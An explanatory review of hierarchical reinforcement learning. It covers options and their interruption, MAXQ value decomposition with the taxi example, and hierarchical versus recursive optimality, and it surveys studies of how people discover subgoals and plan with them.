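So far, each option has run until its own termination function stopped it. This can be wasteful. An agent heading for the east door might slip and land beside the south door, where the route to the goal is shorter. If it must finish its option, it will walk back across the room to the east door.

The values that the agent has already learned tell it when to switch. At each step it compares $Q^\mu(s,o)$, the value of continuing with the current option, with $V^\mu(s)$, the value of choosing afresh. It interrupts the option if

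$$Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s)$$

Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent following this rule does at least as well from every state as one that always finishes its options, and strictly better from any state where an interruption might occur. This is because a single switch raises the expected return, and the same argument applies to every later switch.

They illustrate the gain with a navigation task in which seven options each lead straight to a landmark. The best route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turns towards the next landmark as soon as that looks better, which cuts the corners and shortens the route to 474 steps. The best route using primitive actions takes 425 steps.

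In another example, an agent must push a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to a stop at position 1, and another carries it on to position 2. Finishing the first option means braking almost to a stop halfway, and the trip takes over 200 steps, compared with 121 when the agent can interrupt the option.

The proof assumes the options stay fixed. If the agent is still learning them, as later methods allow, interruption without a penalty can lead to option collapse. When the current option is already the best one, stopping it and picking it again doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so the agent has no reason to let it run. Designers often respond by applying a fixed penalty whenever an option ends. The penalty must be high enough to have an effect, but not so high that the agent sticks with options that no longer help.

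Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replace the fixed cost with one that depends on how much the agent would lose by switching:

$$c(s,o) = \max\Big\{0,\; Q(s,o) - \max_{o' \neq o} Q(s,o') \Big\}$$

The cost is high when the current option is clearly the best and falls to zero when another is at least as good. In a test using Pinball, a simulated task in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles, the goal moved after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, the agent with the varying cost succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed cost. The result comes from ten runs of each method in one simple simulation, so it supports the idea but doesn't show how widely it applies.

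### Why options add no representational power

In a Markov decision process that the agent can fully observe, at least one policy over primitive actions is already optimal. The Markov property means that the best next action depends only on the current state, so knowing which option is in progress cannot improve the choice.

The robot arm halfway between table and shelf is not an exception, because its position is only part of the state. If the state also records where the object is and where it should go, a flat policy can tell whether to pick up or put down. If the agent cannot observe those facts, the running option acts as a kind of memory and can improve the agent's behaviour, though a flat agent with memory could do the same.

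An agent that can choose only from a fixed set of options may miss the best policy, for example when its options lead to doorways but the goal is in the middle of a room. Sutton and colleagues compared learning agents on that task. The agent with only doorway options found the goal sooner at first but did worse in the long run than the agents with primitive actions. An agent with both options and primitive actions avoided this problem, though its advantage over the agent with only primitive actions was smaller than when the goal was a doorway.

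### Two losses from committing to a sub-policy

Even with a good set of sub-policies, an agent can lose reward by always finishing the one it has started. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide this loss into two parts. Execution loss arises when a trained agent finishes a sub-policy even though switching would be better. Policy loss arises during training, when the high-level policy learns choices that are best only for an agent that must finish each sub-policy it starts.

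The example is a grid with a blocked centre, so the agent must go up either a left or a right corridor. Each step gives a reward of −1. The left route to the goal takes 12 steps and the right route takes 14. A special cell at the foot of each corridor carries the agent forward half the time, by two cells on the left and all the way to the top on the right. Each sub-policy directs the agent toward a cell exactly five moves away.

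| High-level policy | Agent finishes each sub-policy | Agent chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Best for finishing sub-policies | −12 | −11 |
| Best for choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

An ordinary hierarchical agent goes left and gets the return of −12. Its first target is one cell above the corner. If the special cell carries it two cells up, it overshoots, and the sub-policy takes it back down. It needs 12 steps whether or not this happens.

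If the agent may choose again at every step, the same high-level policy gives a return of −11. After a lucky jump, the agent picks a target further up and finishes in 10 steps. Without the jump it needs 12, so the average is 11. The execution loss is therefore 1.

A high-level policy designed to choose constantly earns −8 by going right. One step takes the agent to the special cell. If nothing happens, it steps off and back on to try again, which takes two steps each time. On average it fails once before the jump works, and the goal is then five steps away, so the total is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 steps. The policy loss is the difference between −11 and −8, or 3.

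The agent gets the return of −14 when it follows that policy but has to finish each sub-policy it starts. Its first target is halfway up the right corridor, so when the special cell carries it to the top, it has to walk back down to reach the target. The jump saves nothing, and the agent would have done better with the ordinary policy.

The form of interruption that Sutton and colleagues described recovers only the execution loss. To recover the policy loss too, the agent has to learn different high-level choices. Liu and Jing prove that in a two-level hierarchy with fixed sub-policies, the four returns follow this order, though some may be equal. With more levels, choosing again from the top level at every step can make performance worse, because the lower levels may be optimizing their own rewards.

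In Liu and Jing's experiments, letting the agent choose again at every step from the beginning of training worked poorly. Constant switching loses the sustained exploration that sub-policies provide, and it often interrupts sub-policies before they reach the endings they need to learn from. Liu and Jing's main alternative collects experience by running each sub-policy to its end, but updates the high-level values as though the agent could choose again after every step.

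Liu and Jing tested this in the four rooms with Option-Critic, an algorithm that learns its own options. In one version, a third of moves triggered a random slip. Agents with eight options took 28.9 steps on average to reach the goal when they finished each option, and 23.4 when the same agents could choose again at every step. Agents trained with the new updates took 16.8. In a harsher version, where a third of moves sent the agent to a random cell, the averages were 131.3, 104.8 and 69.1. The ranking was the same in all twelve combinations of randomness and number of options they tried, although in some combinations results varied widely between trained agents.

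The evidence from continuous control is more mixed. Liu and Jing tested simulated robots whose high-level policy sets target positions. They didn't change the training, but let the trained agent choose a target position at every step. Success rose from 49% to 72% in a navigation task with added random events, but by only two to three percentage points in three other tasks. They also let a simulated running robot choose an option at every step during the last stage of training. Its average return rose by 0.5% with two options and by 7.4% with eight. The standard deviation across the 50 runs was between 500 and 700 on returns of about 2,200, so neither increase is strong evidence.

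Random events make committing to an option more wasteful, but even without them, the agent in the landmark task wastes 126 steps by going to the exact location of every landmark.

An agent that chooses again at every step makes as many high-level decisions as a flat agent makes moves, so it loses one advantage of hierarchy. Klissarov and colleagues point out that each of these decisions may require a planning computation or a long stretch of reasoning by a language model, and finishing each option before choosing again makes them less frequent. They describe a compromise in which the agent reconsiders every $k$ steps, where a smaller $k$ makes it more responsive but requires more computation. Options can still be useful when $k$ is 1 because, as Sutton and colleagues observe, planning with them may find good values much sooner than planning with single moves.

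## Task graphs and state abstraction: what each level needs to know

An option specifies where a sub-policy may start, how it acts and when it stops, but not which details of the state it can ignore. In the four rooms this hardly matters, because the state is only the cell the agent occupies. A delivery robot's state might also include its battery level, its cargo and the addresses it still has to visit. A sub-policy that learns separately for every combination of these will learn slowly. In hierarchies of machines and MAXQ, two methods from the late 1990s, a designer supplies a structure for the whole task and the agent learns the rest. MAXQ also gives each part of the structure its own simplified state.

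### Programs with some choices left open

In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell (1997) have the designer write an incomplete program for the agent. The program consists of small machines, each with up to four kinds of internal state. An action state performs a primitive action. A call state runs another machine as a subroutine, and a stop state returns control to the machine that made the call. For a choice state, the designer lists several next steps, and the agent learns which is best.

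Their example is a maze of about 3,600 cells with hallways, intersections and obstacles. The top machine chooses a direction at each intersection. A second-level machine moves along the hallway and, at an obstacle, chooses among four strategies, two that follow the wall and two that back away before going forward again. Third-level machines turn the strategy into moves. Following the wall fails at some concave obstacles, while backing away always works but can waste time. The designer can let the agent learn which strategy suits which obstacle.

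The agent learns values only at choice points. It uses the same update as an agent that waits for each option to end, except that the state also includes its place in the program. Parr and Russell prove that the agent converges to the best policy the program allows.

Parr and Russell's agent needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level that Q-learning, a standard flat method, reached after 9,000,000. They point out that the speedup reflects the knowledge in the program. The comparison shows how much good prior knowledge can help, but it doesn't count the designer's effort in providing it.

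### The taxi task as a graph of subtasks

The machines reduce the number of choices, but the value of each choice can still depend on every detail of the environment. Dietterich (2000) aimed to simplify the values too in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*.

His main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid with four marked squares: red, green, blue and yellow. A passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up the passenger or put the passenger down. The reward is −1 for each action, +20 for a delivery and −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or put down. There are 25 taxi positions, 5 passenger locations (the marked squares and the taxi itself) and 4 destinations, which makes 500 states.

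The designer draws a task graph that shows which subtasks can call which others:

- Root, the whole task, can call Get and Put.
- Get can call Navigate or the pick-up action.
- Put can call Navigate or the put-down action.
- Navigate takes a target square as input and can call only the four moves.

Get and Put share Navigate, so the taxi has to learn the route to each marked square only once. The graph doesn't fix the order of the calls, so the taxi has to learn that too.

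For each subtask, the designer specifies when it ends, what it may call, and a subgoal reward for each way it can end. The agent learns the policies itself, at all levels at the same time, although a higher level can settle only after the levels below it have.

### Splitting one value into parts

Let $V(i,s)$ be the reward the agent can expect from state $s$ until subtask $i$ ends. If $i$ begins by calling $a$, which may be another subtask or a primitive action, the value of that call has two parts:

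$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

$V(a,s)$ is the reward earned while $a$ runs. The completion value $C(i,s,a)$ is the reward expected after $a$ ends and before $i$ ends. If $a$ is a subtask, its value splits again in the same way, until the calculation reaches a primitive action.

Suppose the taxi is one square south of red, where the passenger is waiting, and the passenger wants to go to blue, seven moves from red. Root calls Get, Get calls Navigate with red as the target, and Navigate calls "north". The value of the state is the sum of four terms:

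- $V(\text{north}, s) = -1$, the cost of the move.
- $C(\text{Navigate(red)}, s, \text{north}) = 0$, because the taxi has then arrived.
- $C(\text{Get}, s, \text{Navigate(red)}) = -1$, because the taxi still has to pick up the passenger.
- $C(\text{Root}, s, \text{Get}) = -7 - 1 + 20 = 12$, for the drive, putting the passenger down and the delivery reward.

The total is $-1 + 0 - 1 + 12 = 10$. Counting directly gives the same answer, since the trip takes ten actions and earns 20.

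The agent stores the completion values and the rewards of primitive actions, and calculates everything else from them. When $a$ ends in state $s'$ after $N$ steps, the agent updates the completion value:

$$C(i,s,a) \leftarrow C(i,s,a) + \alpha\big[\, \gamma^N V(i,s') - C(i,s,a) \big]$$

Subgoal rewards would distort these estimates because they are not part of the real task. Dietterich's full algorithm therefore learns two completion values for each call, one that includes the subgoal reward and guides choices inside the subtask, and one without it that the levels above use.

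### What each subtask can ignore

The value of 10 depends on the whole state, but none of its four terms does. Every move gives a reward of −1 wherever the taxi is. Navigate needs the taxi's position and its target, but not the passenger's destination or whether the passenger is on board. Root needs the destination but not the taxi's starting position, because Get always ends with the taxi at the passenger's square. Dietterich calls subtasks like Get "funnels" because they lead from many starting states to a few end states.

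These simplifications reduce the number of values Navigate needs from 8,000 (4 moves × 4 targets × 500 states) to 400 (4 moves × 4 targets × 25 positions). Root needs 16 values for calling Get, one for each pair of pick-up square and destination. It needs none for Put, because a successful Put ends the task and no reward can follow.

| Part of the task graph | Values stored without state abstraction | Values stored with it |
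|---|---|---|
| Rewards of the six primitive actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

A flat agent stores 3,000 values, one for each of six actions in each of 500 states. This is fewer than the hierarchy needs without abstraction, but the flat agent cannot use abstraction to reduce the number as much as the hierarchy can. Its value for moving north includes the reward for the rest of the trip, so it depends on where the passenger is going.

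The saving at Root relies on the taxi task having no discount. With a discount, a distant taxi makes the delivery reward arrive later and count for less, so the taxi's position matters again. One solution is to store the expected discount separately. Because Get always ends in the same state for a given passenger location and destination, its completion value is the expected discount multiplied by the value of that end state. The discount needs 100 numbers, for 25 taxi positions and 4 pick-up squares, and the end-state values still need only 16.

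Dietterich tested the method on a harder version of the task, in which moves sometimes slip and the passenger sometimes changes destination after the pick-up. Without state abstraction, MAXQ took longer to converge than flat Q-learning. With state abstraction, it found the best policy its hierarchy allows after about 40,000 steps, while the flat agent needed roughly twice as many to do as well. The flat agent later did better, because the MAXQ taxi had to finish each subtask and so responded slowly when the passenger changed destination. MAXQ caught up once the taxi could choose again from Root after every move.

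*State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* concludes that state abstraction is essential in most cases. An exception is a maze of the kind Parr and Russell used, which has no irrelevant variables. MAXQ stored 52,043 values there, more than three times as many as a flat agent, but Dietterich found that it converged about ten times faster. This is probably because the task graph ruled out a lot of useless behaviour, as Parr and Russell's machines also do.

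### When the best subtask policy is bad for the whole task

A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward of all the policies the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given its own subgoal rewards and the policies of the subtasks it calls. Parr and Russell's method finds a hierarchically optimal policy, while MAXQ finds a recursively optimal one.

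Dietterich illustrates the difference with two rooms joined by an upper and a lower door. A robot in the left room must reach a goal in the right room in as few moves as possible. The subtask Exit ends at either door, with the same subgoal reward for both. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. If the robot starts five moves from the upper door and three from the lower one, Exit takes the lower door because it is closer, and the whole trip takes 3 + 6 = 9 moves. Leaving by the upper door would have taken 5 + 2 = 7. The robot's policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

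The designer can correct this by setting the subgoal rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one. Exit then compares 7 with 9 and chooses correctly. But those rewards are wrong as soon as the goal moves. To choose well for every goal, Exit would need the goal's position, which is the kind of detail that state abstraction removes. With equal rewards for both doors, the robot can reuse Exit unchanged for any goal, though some trips will be longer.

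The loss can be much larger than two moves. If the square beside the upper door carries a large penalty and the designer's subgoal rewards still lead the robot to that door, it will incur the penalty every time. Dietterich notes that the gap between the two kinds of optimality has no upper limit. Subtasks can also undo each other's work. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer lets the subtask for the right room succeed either at the goal or at a door. A door is nearer than the goal from most cells, so the robot goes back to the left room, Exit sends it to the right room again, and it never reaches the goal.

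An agent can partly avoid the choice between reusable subtasks and the best overall policy. According to *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017), agents written in ALisp, a programming language that Andre and Russell used for hierarchical reinforcement learning, can ignore irrelevant parts of the state and remain optimal. One way is to add a third term to MAXQ's two, for the reward expected after the current subtask ends. In the two rooms, this term would include the difference between the doors, while the values for walking inside the room could still ignore the goal. However, the third term may depend on many variables, in which case the agent loses some of the savings.

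### Fitting the detail to the level

In the taxi task, a designer can see which variables matter by reading the rules, but a small change can make this harder. Dietterich adds a fuel tank, a filling station and a penalty of 20 for running out of fuel. Fuel then matters to Navigate, even though the shortest route is the same with a full tank or a nearly empty one, because the penalty arrives during a move, while Navigate is running, and predicting it requires the fuel level. Fuel therefore cannot be left out, and every stored value has to depend on it.

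In Dietterich's solution, the designer splits the reward between tasks. Navigate receives the penalty for each move, while Root, which decides when to refuel, receives the penalty for an empty tank. He found this split easy to make in every problem he studied, but left open how an agent could make it by itself.

A robot's planner can work out how to move a drink to the table using only the fact that the container can be grasped, but the controller for the hand needs the container's shape. Eppe and colleagues describe the planner's knowledge as a slot, "the target of reaching", that any graspable object can fill. The same plan therefore works for a wine glass and a teapot, although the hand must grip one by the stem and the other by the handle.

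Dietterich's conditions specify when this division is safe. The planner can ignore an object's shape only if shape doesn't affect the outcome of the grasp or the reward for it. If the hand drops one wine glass in five but never a teapot, the planner needs an estimate of the chance of success as well as the label "graspable". The right level of detail therefore depends on the hand's skill and may change as the hand improves.

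In 2022, Eppe and colleagues found that most of the mechanisms they considered necessary for this kind of problem-solving already existed in artificial systems, including abstraction over states and actions, curiosity and mental simulation. No single system combined them. Most hierarchical agents had only two levels, and few used planning to choose their next high-level action. Some systems paired a planner for high-level decisions with a reinforcement learner for motor control, and Eppe and colleagues concluded that planning is especially useful where the high-level states and actions are discrete. No artificial system had matched the crow's tool use in a continuous physical space.

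Language models are another source of high-level descriptions. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot that uses one to plan over meaningful skills instead of searching through sequences of motor commands. A skill name such as "pick up the glass" leaves out the glass's shape, which is useful as long as the grasp is reliable. If the robot often drops that glass, the planner needs to get that information from the controller or from experience, because the skill name doesn't include it.

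## Whether people learn and plan with sub-policies

Engineers designed options for machines, but psychologists have used them to make predictions about people. An agent that learns with options must keep track of which option is running, store separate values for each one, and learn something when it reaches a subgoal. A flat agent does none of this, so experimenters can look for signs of these processes in people's choices, response times and brain activity.

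### From options to brain areas

Many reinforcement learning methods adjust values using the reward prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it got:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The error is positive when a step turns out better than expected and negative when it turns out worse. In the 1990s, neuroscientists proposed that brief changes in the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signal this quantity. Botvinick, Niv and Barto (2009) asked what else the brain would need in order to learn with options. Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues (2013), in *Divide and Conquer*, summarise their answer:

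| What the agent needs | Proposed brain area | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the current option | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and nearby frontal areas | Cells there represent whole sets of rules or particular sequences of actions |
| The option's policy | Dorsolateral striatum | These frontal areas have strong connections to it |
| The option's own values | Orbitofrontal cortex | Its responses to reward change with the person's current strategy |
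| Prediction errors that span a whole option | Dopamine system | A mathematical analysis of dopamine allows for actions of varying length |

Other theories of how the brain controls action could also explain most of this evidence, but hierarchical reinforcement learning makes a more distinctive prediction about subgoals. A sub-policy learns from its own subgoal reward, which neuroscientists call pseudo-reward. If the brain works this way, it should produce a prediction error whenever a subgoal becomes easier or harder to reach, even when the final reward is unaffected.

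### A package that moves

Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues (2011) tested this prediction with a courier game in which the player steers a truck to a package and then delivers it to a house. On some trips, the package jumps to a new place while the truck is on its way.

Suppose the truck is 3 units from the package and the package is 7 units from the house, and the package then jumps to a place 5 units from each. The whole trip is still 10 units long, so a flat agent's prediction error is zero. For an agent running the sub-policy "fetch the package", the subgoal is now 2 units further away, which should produce a negative error. All the places that keep the total at 10 lie on an ellipse around the truck and the house. A jump to the mirror-image point on the other side of the line between them changes neither distance, so researchers can use it to measure how much of the brain's response is simply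 surprise at the jump.

The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp and used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure changes in blood flow in the brain. According to Diuk and colleagues, the researchers found activity consistent with subgoal prediction errors in several areas, including the anterior cingulate cortex, insula, habenula and amygdala. This tests the theory directly, because a flat learner should have no error at all. But these areas also respond to many other events, so the activity alone does not prove that the players were using the errors to improve a sub-policy.

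### Two prediction errors at once

Options also imply that one event can teach an agent two things. Diuk and colleagues tested this with a gambling game that 28 people played 120 times each in an fMRI scanner. The player chose one of two casinos, which then displayed a target between 2 and 10 points. The casino had four slot machines, each giving 0 to 5 points, and the player chose two. The player won 10 cents for reaching the target and lost 10 cents for missing it.

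The player learned from the second machine's payout both how good that machine was and whether they had beaten the casino. The two could conflict. Suppose the target is 6, the first machine pays 4, and the player expects 4 more from the second. If the second pays only 2, that is less than expected, but the total still reaches 6 and the player wins the 10 cents.

Activity in the ventral striatum, an area that receives a lot of dopamine, correlated with the prediction errors for the first machine, the second machine and the casino as a whole. The errors for the second machine and the casino occurred at the same moment, although early theories held that dopamine cells all broadcast a single error. The result suggests that the brain can learn at two levels at once. However, the game displayed both levels on the screen, so the players did not have to discover the hierarchy.

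### The most efficient set of subgoals

Subgoals can also help people plan by shortening the sequence they have to imagine. Botvinick and Weinstein simulated planners that had a one-in-ten chance of losing their place at each imagined step. Such a planner would get to the end of a twenty-step plan 12% of the time, but would finish a plan of three jumps between subgoals 73% of the time.

The subgoals have to be good ones, though. Doorway sub-policies help an agent in the four rooms, but Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, found that sub-policies for reaching corners make it learn much more slowly than a flat agent. They define the best hierarchy as the one that makes the right behaviour easiest to find by trial and error, across all the tasks the agent will face. If an agent filled in its policies at random, the probability of getting everything right with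 hierarchy $H$ would be

$$P(\text{right behaviour} \mid H) = \prod_i \frac{1}{k_i}$$

Here $i$ runs over the decisions the agent has to get right, and $k_i$ is the number of choices at each one. A decision inside a sub-policy counts only once, however many tasks use that sub-policy, but every sub-policy adds a choice wherever it can start.

For example, suppose every state has three moves and ten tasks share the same four-step stretch. A flat agent has to get 40 separate decisions right, and its chance of guessing them all is one in $3^{40}$, or about one in 12 billion billion. An agent with a sub-policy for the stretch has to get four decisions right once, then pick the sub-policy from four choices in each task. Its chance is one in $3^4 \times 4^{10}$, or about one in 85 million.

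Solway and colleagues tested whether people find the subgoals this formula identifies. In the first experiment, 40 people learned which of ten places in an imaginary town were next to each other, without ever seeing a map. The town consisted of two clusters joined by a single link, and every place had three neighbours. The researchers then asked participants where to put a bus stop that would be reachable from anywhere in the town. After adjustment for chance, people chose the two places at the ends of the link 4.4 times as often as the others.

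Three more experiments tested for the same structure, with no mention of a bus stop. Ten people asked to name any one place on the shortest route between two others tended to name the bottleneck between the clusters. Another 21 people were quicker to judge whether a place lay on the shortest route when that place was the bottleneck. In the third experiment, 35 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one of which crossed fewer boundaries between the regions in the best hierarchy. Seventeen people mostly chose that solution and seven mostly chose the other.

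These results show that people notice bottlenecks and use them in planning. They are weaker evidence for this particular formula, because simpler rules would pick out the same bottlenecks.

### Clusters that depend on experience

Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, propose that people assume the world is divided into clusters and infer the clusters from what they observe. The theory uses Bayes' rule:

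$$P(H \mid D) \propto P(D \mid H)\,P(H)$$

$H$ is a possible division into clusters and $D$ is everything the person has seen. A division is more probable if it has a moderate number of clusters, with many links inside them and few between them. It is also more probable if trips usually start and end in the same cluster, or if places in the same cluster give similar rewards.

To separate the effect of trips from the effect of layout, Tomov and colleagues used a virtual subway with ten stations in a ring, which has no bottlenecks. In training, 87 people repeatedly travelled from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 10 to 7, with some random trips mixed in. The theory predicts three clusters: stations 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. The researchers then asked people to go from 6 to 1, which takes five moves in either direction. The route through station 5 crosses one cluster boundary, and the route through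 station 7 crosses two. As predicted, more people set off towards station 5 (58 of the 87).

The clusters could also mislead people. When the researchers removed station 10, the route through station 7 became one move shorter than the alternative, but 53 of 78 people with similar training still started along the longer one. People who had practised only random trips did this significantly less often.

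A further experiment kept the whole map visible, so poor memory of the layout could not explain the mistake. After the misleading training, 52 of 119 people (44%) started on the longer route, compared with 43 of 178 (24%) in two control groups. Training that favoured helpful clusters did not make people significantly better than the controls in either experiment.

Another experiment used the same ring but gave neighbouring stations equal rewards. Of the 174 people, 102 chose the route that crossed fewer reward boundaries. The effect is modest. People could choose where to go on some training trips, so the rewards may have affected their route choices partly by changing the trips they took.

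### Shorter routes against less planning

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, treat planning time as a cost. The value of going from place $s$ to subgoal $z$ is

$$R(s,z) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\text{steps taken} - \text{planning time}\big]$$

The value of a plan is the sum of the values of its legs. The best set of subgoals gives the highest average value over all the trips a person might have to make.

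Suppose there are three ways forward from every place and the goal is eight steps away. A planner that searches every eight-step path must consider $3^8 = 6{,}561$ of them. Going through a familiar café might add two steps, but the planner can then search five steps to the café and five from there to the goal, which is only $2 \times 3^5 = 486$ paths. The detour is worthwhile if checking a path takes anything close to the effort of taking a step. Unlike the efficiency that Solway and colleagues describe, this benefit does not require reuse across tasks.

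The best subgoals depend on how a person searches. Correa and colleagues considered several search methods, including a random walk and iterative deepening, which checks all paths up to one length before trying longer ones. A subgoal can lengthen a random walk, because the walk might otherwise reach the goal by chance without passing through the subgoal.

Their experiment included 806 people and 30 networks of eight places. The places appeared on screen in a random order around a circle, so people could not judge distances by eye. After 30 long trips mixed with short ones, people answered questions about which places they would use as subgoals. The table compares how well different rules predicted people's answers when they were asked directly for a subgoal. Scores measure improvement over random guessing, so higher is better.

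| Rule for choosing subgoals | Score |
|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 |
| Planning cost with iterative deepening | 5,183 |
| Planning cost with breadth-first search | 4,413 |
| Most efficient hierarchy (Solway and colleagues) | 3,930 |
| Inferred clusters (Tomov and colleagues) | 3,679 |
| How often the person had visited each place | 3,223 |
| Planning cost with a random walk | 687 |

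Betweenness centrality measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. It gives nearly the same recommendations as planning cost with iterative deepening, so Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like it as a heuristic. Calculating it exactly would still require finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places, which people probably don't do.

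The subgoals people named were only loosely related to the routes they had taken. When there were several shortest routes, people had taken one through their stated subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. The instructions also suggested setting subgoals. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about whether they would use any without prompting.

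### Where the three theories disagree

In the ten-place town that Solway and colleagues used, all three theories give the two ends of the link between the clusters as subgoals. They differ when a single place joins two parts of a network. In the planning-cost theory, that place is the subgoal. The most efficient hierarchy uses places on both sides of the boundary, and it is unclear which of them should count as the subgoal. The cluster theory uses a boundary that few links cross, which may not touch the connecting place.

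In a network with no obvious clusters, the planning-cost theory predicts that people will choose subgoals in central places, which are close to everything else, while the cluster theory spreads its predictions over many places. People's choices were closer to the planning-cost predictions in both kinds of network. Part of the planning-cost theory's advantage may come from how Correa and colleagues converted clusters into subgoals, since the other two theories do not specify this step.

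If all trips are equally likely, every station in the subway ring has the same centrality, so the layout gives no reason to prefer one direction. Tomov and colleagues argue that the theory of the most efficient hierarchy cannot explain their results because it assumes a fixed set of trips. The version Solway and colleagues tested does assume this, but their general formula allows any set of tasks. The planning-cost formula also includes how often each trip occurs. Either theory might therefore explain the effect of training if it took the practised trips into account, but both would have more difficulty explaining a preference based on rewards alone.

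### Where people look before they move

Eye movements offer some clues about how people plan. In *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo (2026) gave 34 people in virtual reality 15 seconds to study each map from above before steering a boat through it. Two goals were hidden among three or six possible locations, so a good plan had to allow for empty locations.

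People's eyes first made large jumps across the map, then smaller jumps with longer pauses. Their gaze moved quickly outwards from the starting point and then gradually back towards it. The researchers interpret this as people choosing landmarks first and then filling in the route. The most successful participants looked earlier at places from which they could work out where both goals were, while the least successful initially spent more time looking at the nearest fork.

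Gordon and colleagues also measured how much blocking or opening each part of the map would change the distances to the goals. The size of this effect across the whole map best predicted where people looked. A similar measure based only on distances from the starting point predicted gaze poorly, but short routes with good views of the goals predicted it almost as well as the best measure. The researchers did not fit competing models of planning to the eye movements. The pattern is suggestive but not conclusive, because a flat search that worked backwards from the goals might also produce a gaze that returns to the start.

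### Reusing old rules in new situations

If people store sub-policies, they should be able to reuse one when it becomes useful again. Eckstein and Collins (2020), in *Computational evidence for hierarchically structured reinforcement learning in humans*, tested this with a game. Players learned by trial and error which of three items to feed each of four aliens, and the correct items depended on which of three seasons it was.

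Their hierarchical model first chooses a set of rules $m$ for the season $c$, then chooses an item $a$ for the alien $s$. The reward $r$ updates both choices:

$$Q(m \mid c) \leftarrow Q(m \mid c) + \alpha_m\big[r - Q(m \mid c)\big]$$

$$Q(a \mid s,m) \leftarrow Q(a \mid s,m) + \alpha_a\big[r - Q(a \mid s,m)\big]$$

A flat model learned a separate value for every combination of season, alien and item. A Bayesian model also had sets of rules, but it chose among them by how reliable they seemed, without learning how much reward each one brought.

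In one phase, clouds hid the season. After each change of season, players saw four different aliens in a row, so a flat learner could not improve until an alien appeared again. People improved over those first four aliens, which suggests that feedback about one alien helped them recover a whole set of rules. Treating rules as a set also caused mistakes when the season was visible. On the first trial after a change, people were more likely to use the old season's rule than the correct one.

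The next table gives Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the observed behaviour is under the hierarchical model than under each alternative.

| Behaviour | Compared with flat model | Compared with Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering old rules when the season is hidden | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Using the previous season's rules by mistake | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| Preferring seasons with higher rewards | 1,172 | Not compared |
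| Avoiding items that no known set of rules supports | 1.8 | 45.6 |
| Favouring the best-rewarded rules in a new season | 1.6 | 32.0 |

The flat model was worst at reproducing the mistakes and the preferences between seasons, while the Bayesian model was worst at reproducing behaviour in a new season. Only the hierarchical model reproduced all the main patterns using the same settings. Eckstein and Collins point out that a Bayesian model that also tracked rewards might do equally well, so the comparison is stronger evidence that people learn values at two levels than that they learn them in this particular way.

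Each choice in this game takes a single step, so a set of rules in it is not a full option. Xia and Collins studied sequences of choices and found that, when exploring new situations, people combined options they already had. *Credit assignment in hierarchical option transfer* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2022) extended that work to test whether learning a new option damages an old one. On each trial, people saw a shape and pressed keys until they found the correct one out of four. A second shape then appeared, and its correct key depended on the first shape. Reaching the second shape acted as a subgoal.

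After people had learned two sets of sequences, the researchers changed some of the second-stage answers. Over the first ten trials, people needed 0.30 more key presses per trial than before, which suggests that they were trying old options that no longer worked. The slowdown was no greater when four answers conflicted with the old ones than when two did. When the original sequences returned, people performed as well as they had before the change, so they had apparently stored the new sequences without overwriting the old ones.

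Reuse had limits even in this experiment. People who encountered the same changed sequences again did no better than people encountering them for the first time. The researchers also excluded 184 of the 412 participants, mostly from the online group, because they had not learned the original sequences well enough. The findings therefore describe only people who had learned those sequences well.

### Whether the hierarchy has to be built in

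Good subgoals might come from a part of the mind that divides up problems, or they might be a by-product of learning to predict what comes next. In *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior*, Wientjes and Holroyd (2024) compared these possibilities using a virtual museum with 15 rooms in three wings. People had to find one painting after another without seeing a floor plan.

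The successor representation is a table of predictions about future visits. For each room $s$, it gives the expected number of later visits to every room $s'$, with distant visits counting for less:

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s') \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(s_t = s')$ is 1 if the person is in room $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Rooms in the same wing usually lead to one another, so their predictions are similar. Each wing therefore appears as a group of similar rows, even though the table has no entry for wings.

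After exclusions, the study had 120 participants. The successor representation best predicted how quickly they responded, while a model that explicitly represented the wings best predicted which way they went. People whose response times reflected the wings more strongly also earned more and reconstructed the floor plan more accurately. Wientjes and Holroyd conclude that learned predictions support the hierarchy people use for planning, though the evidence is correlational and the model with explicit wings still fitted the choices better.

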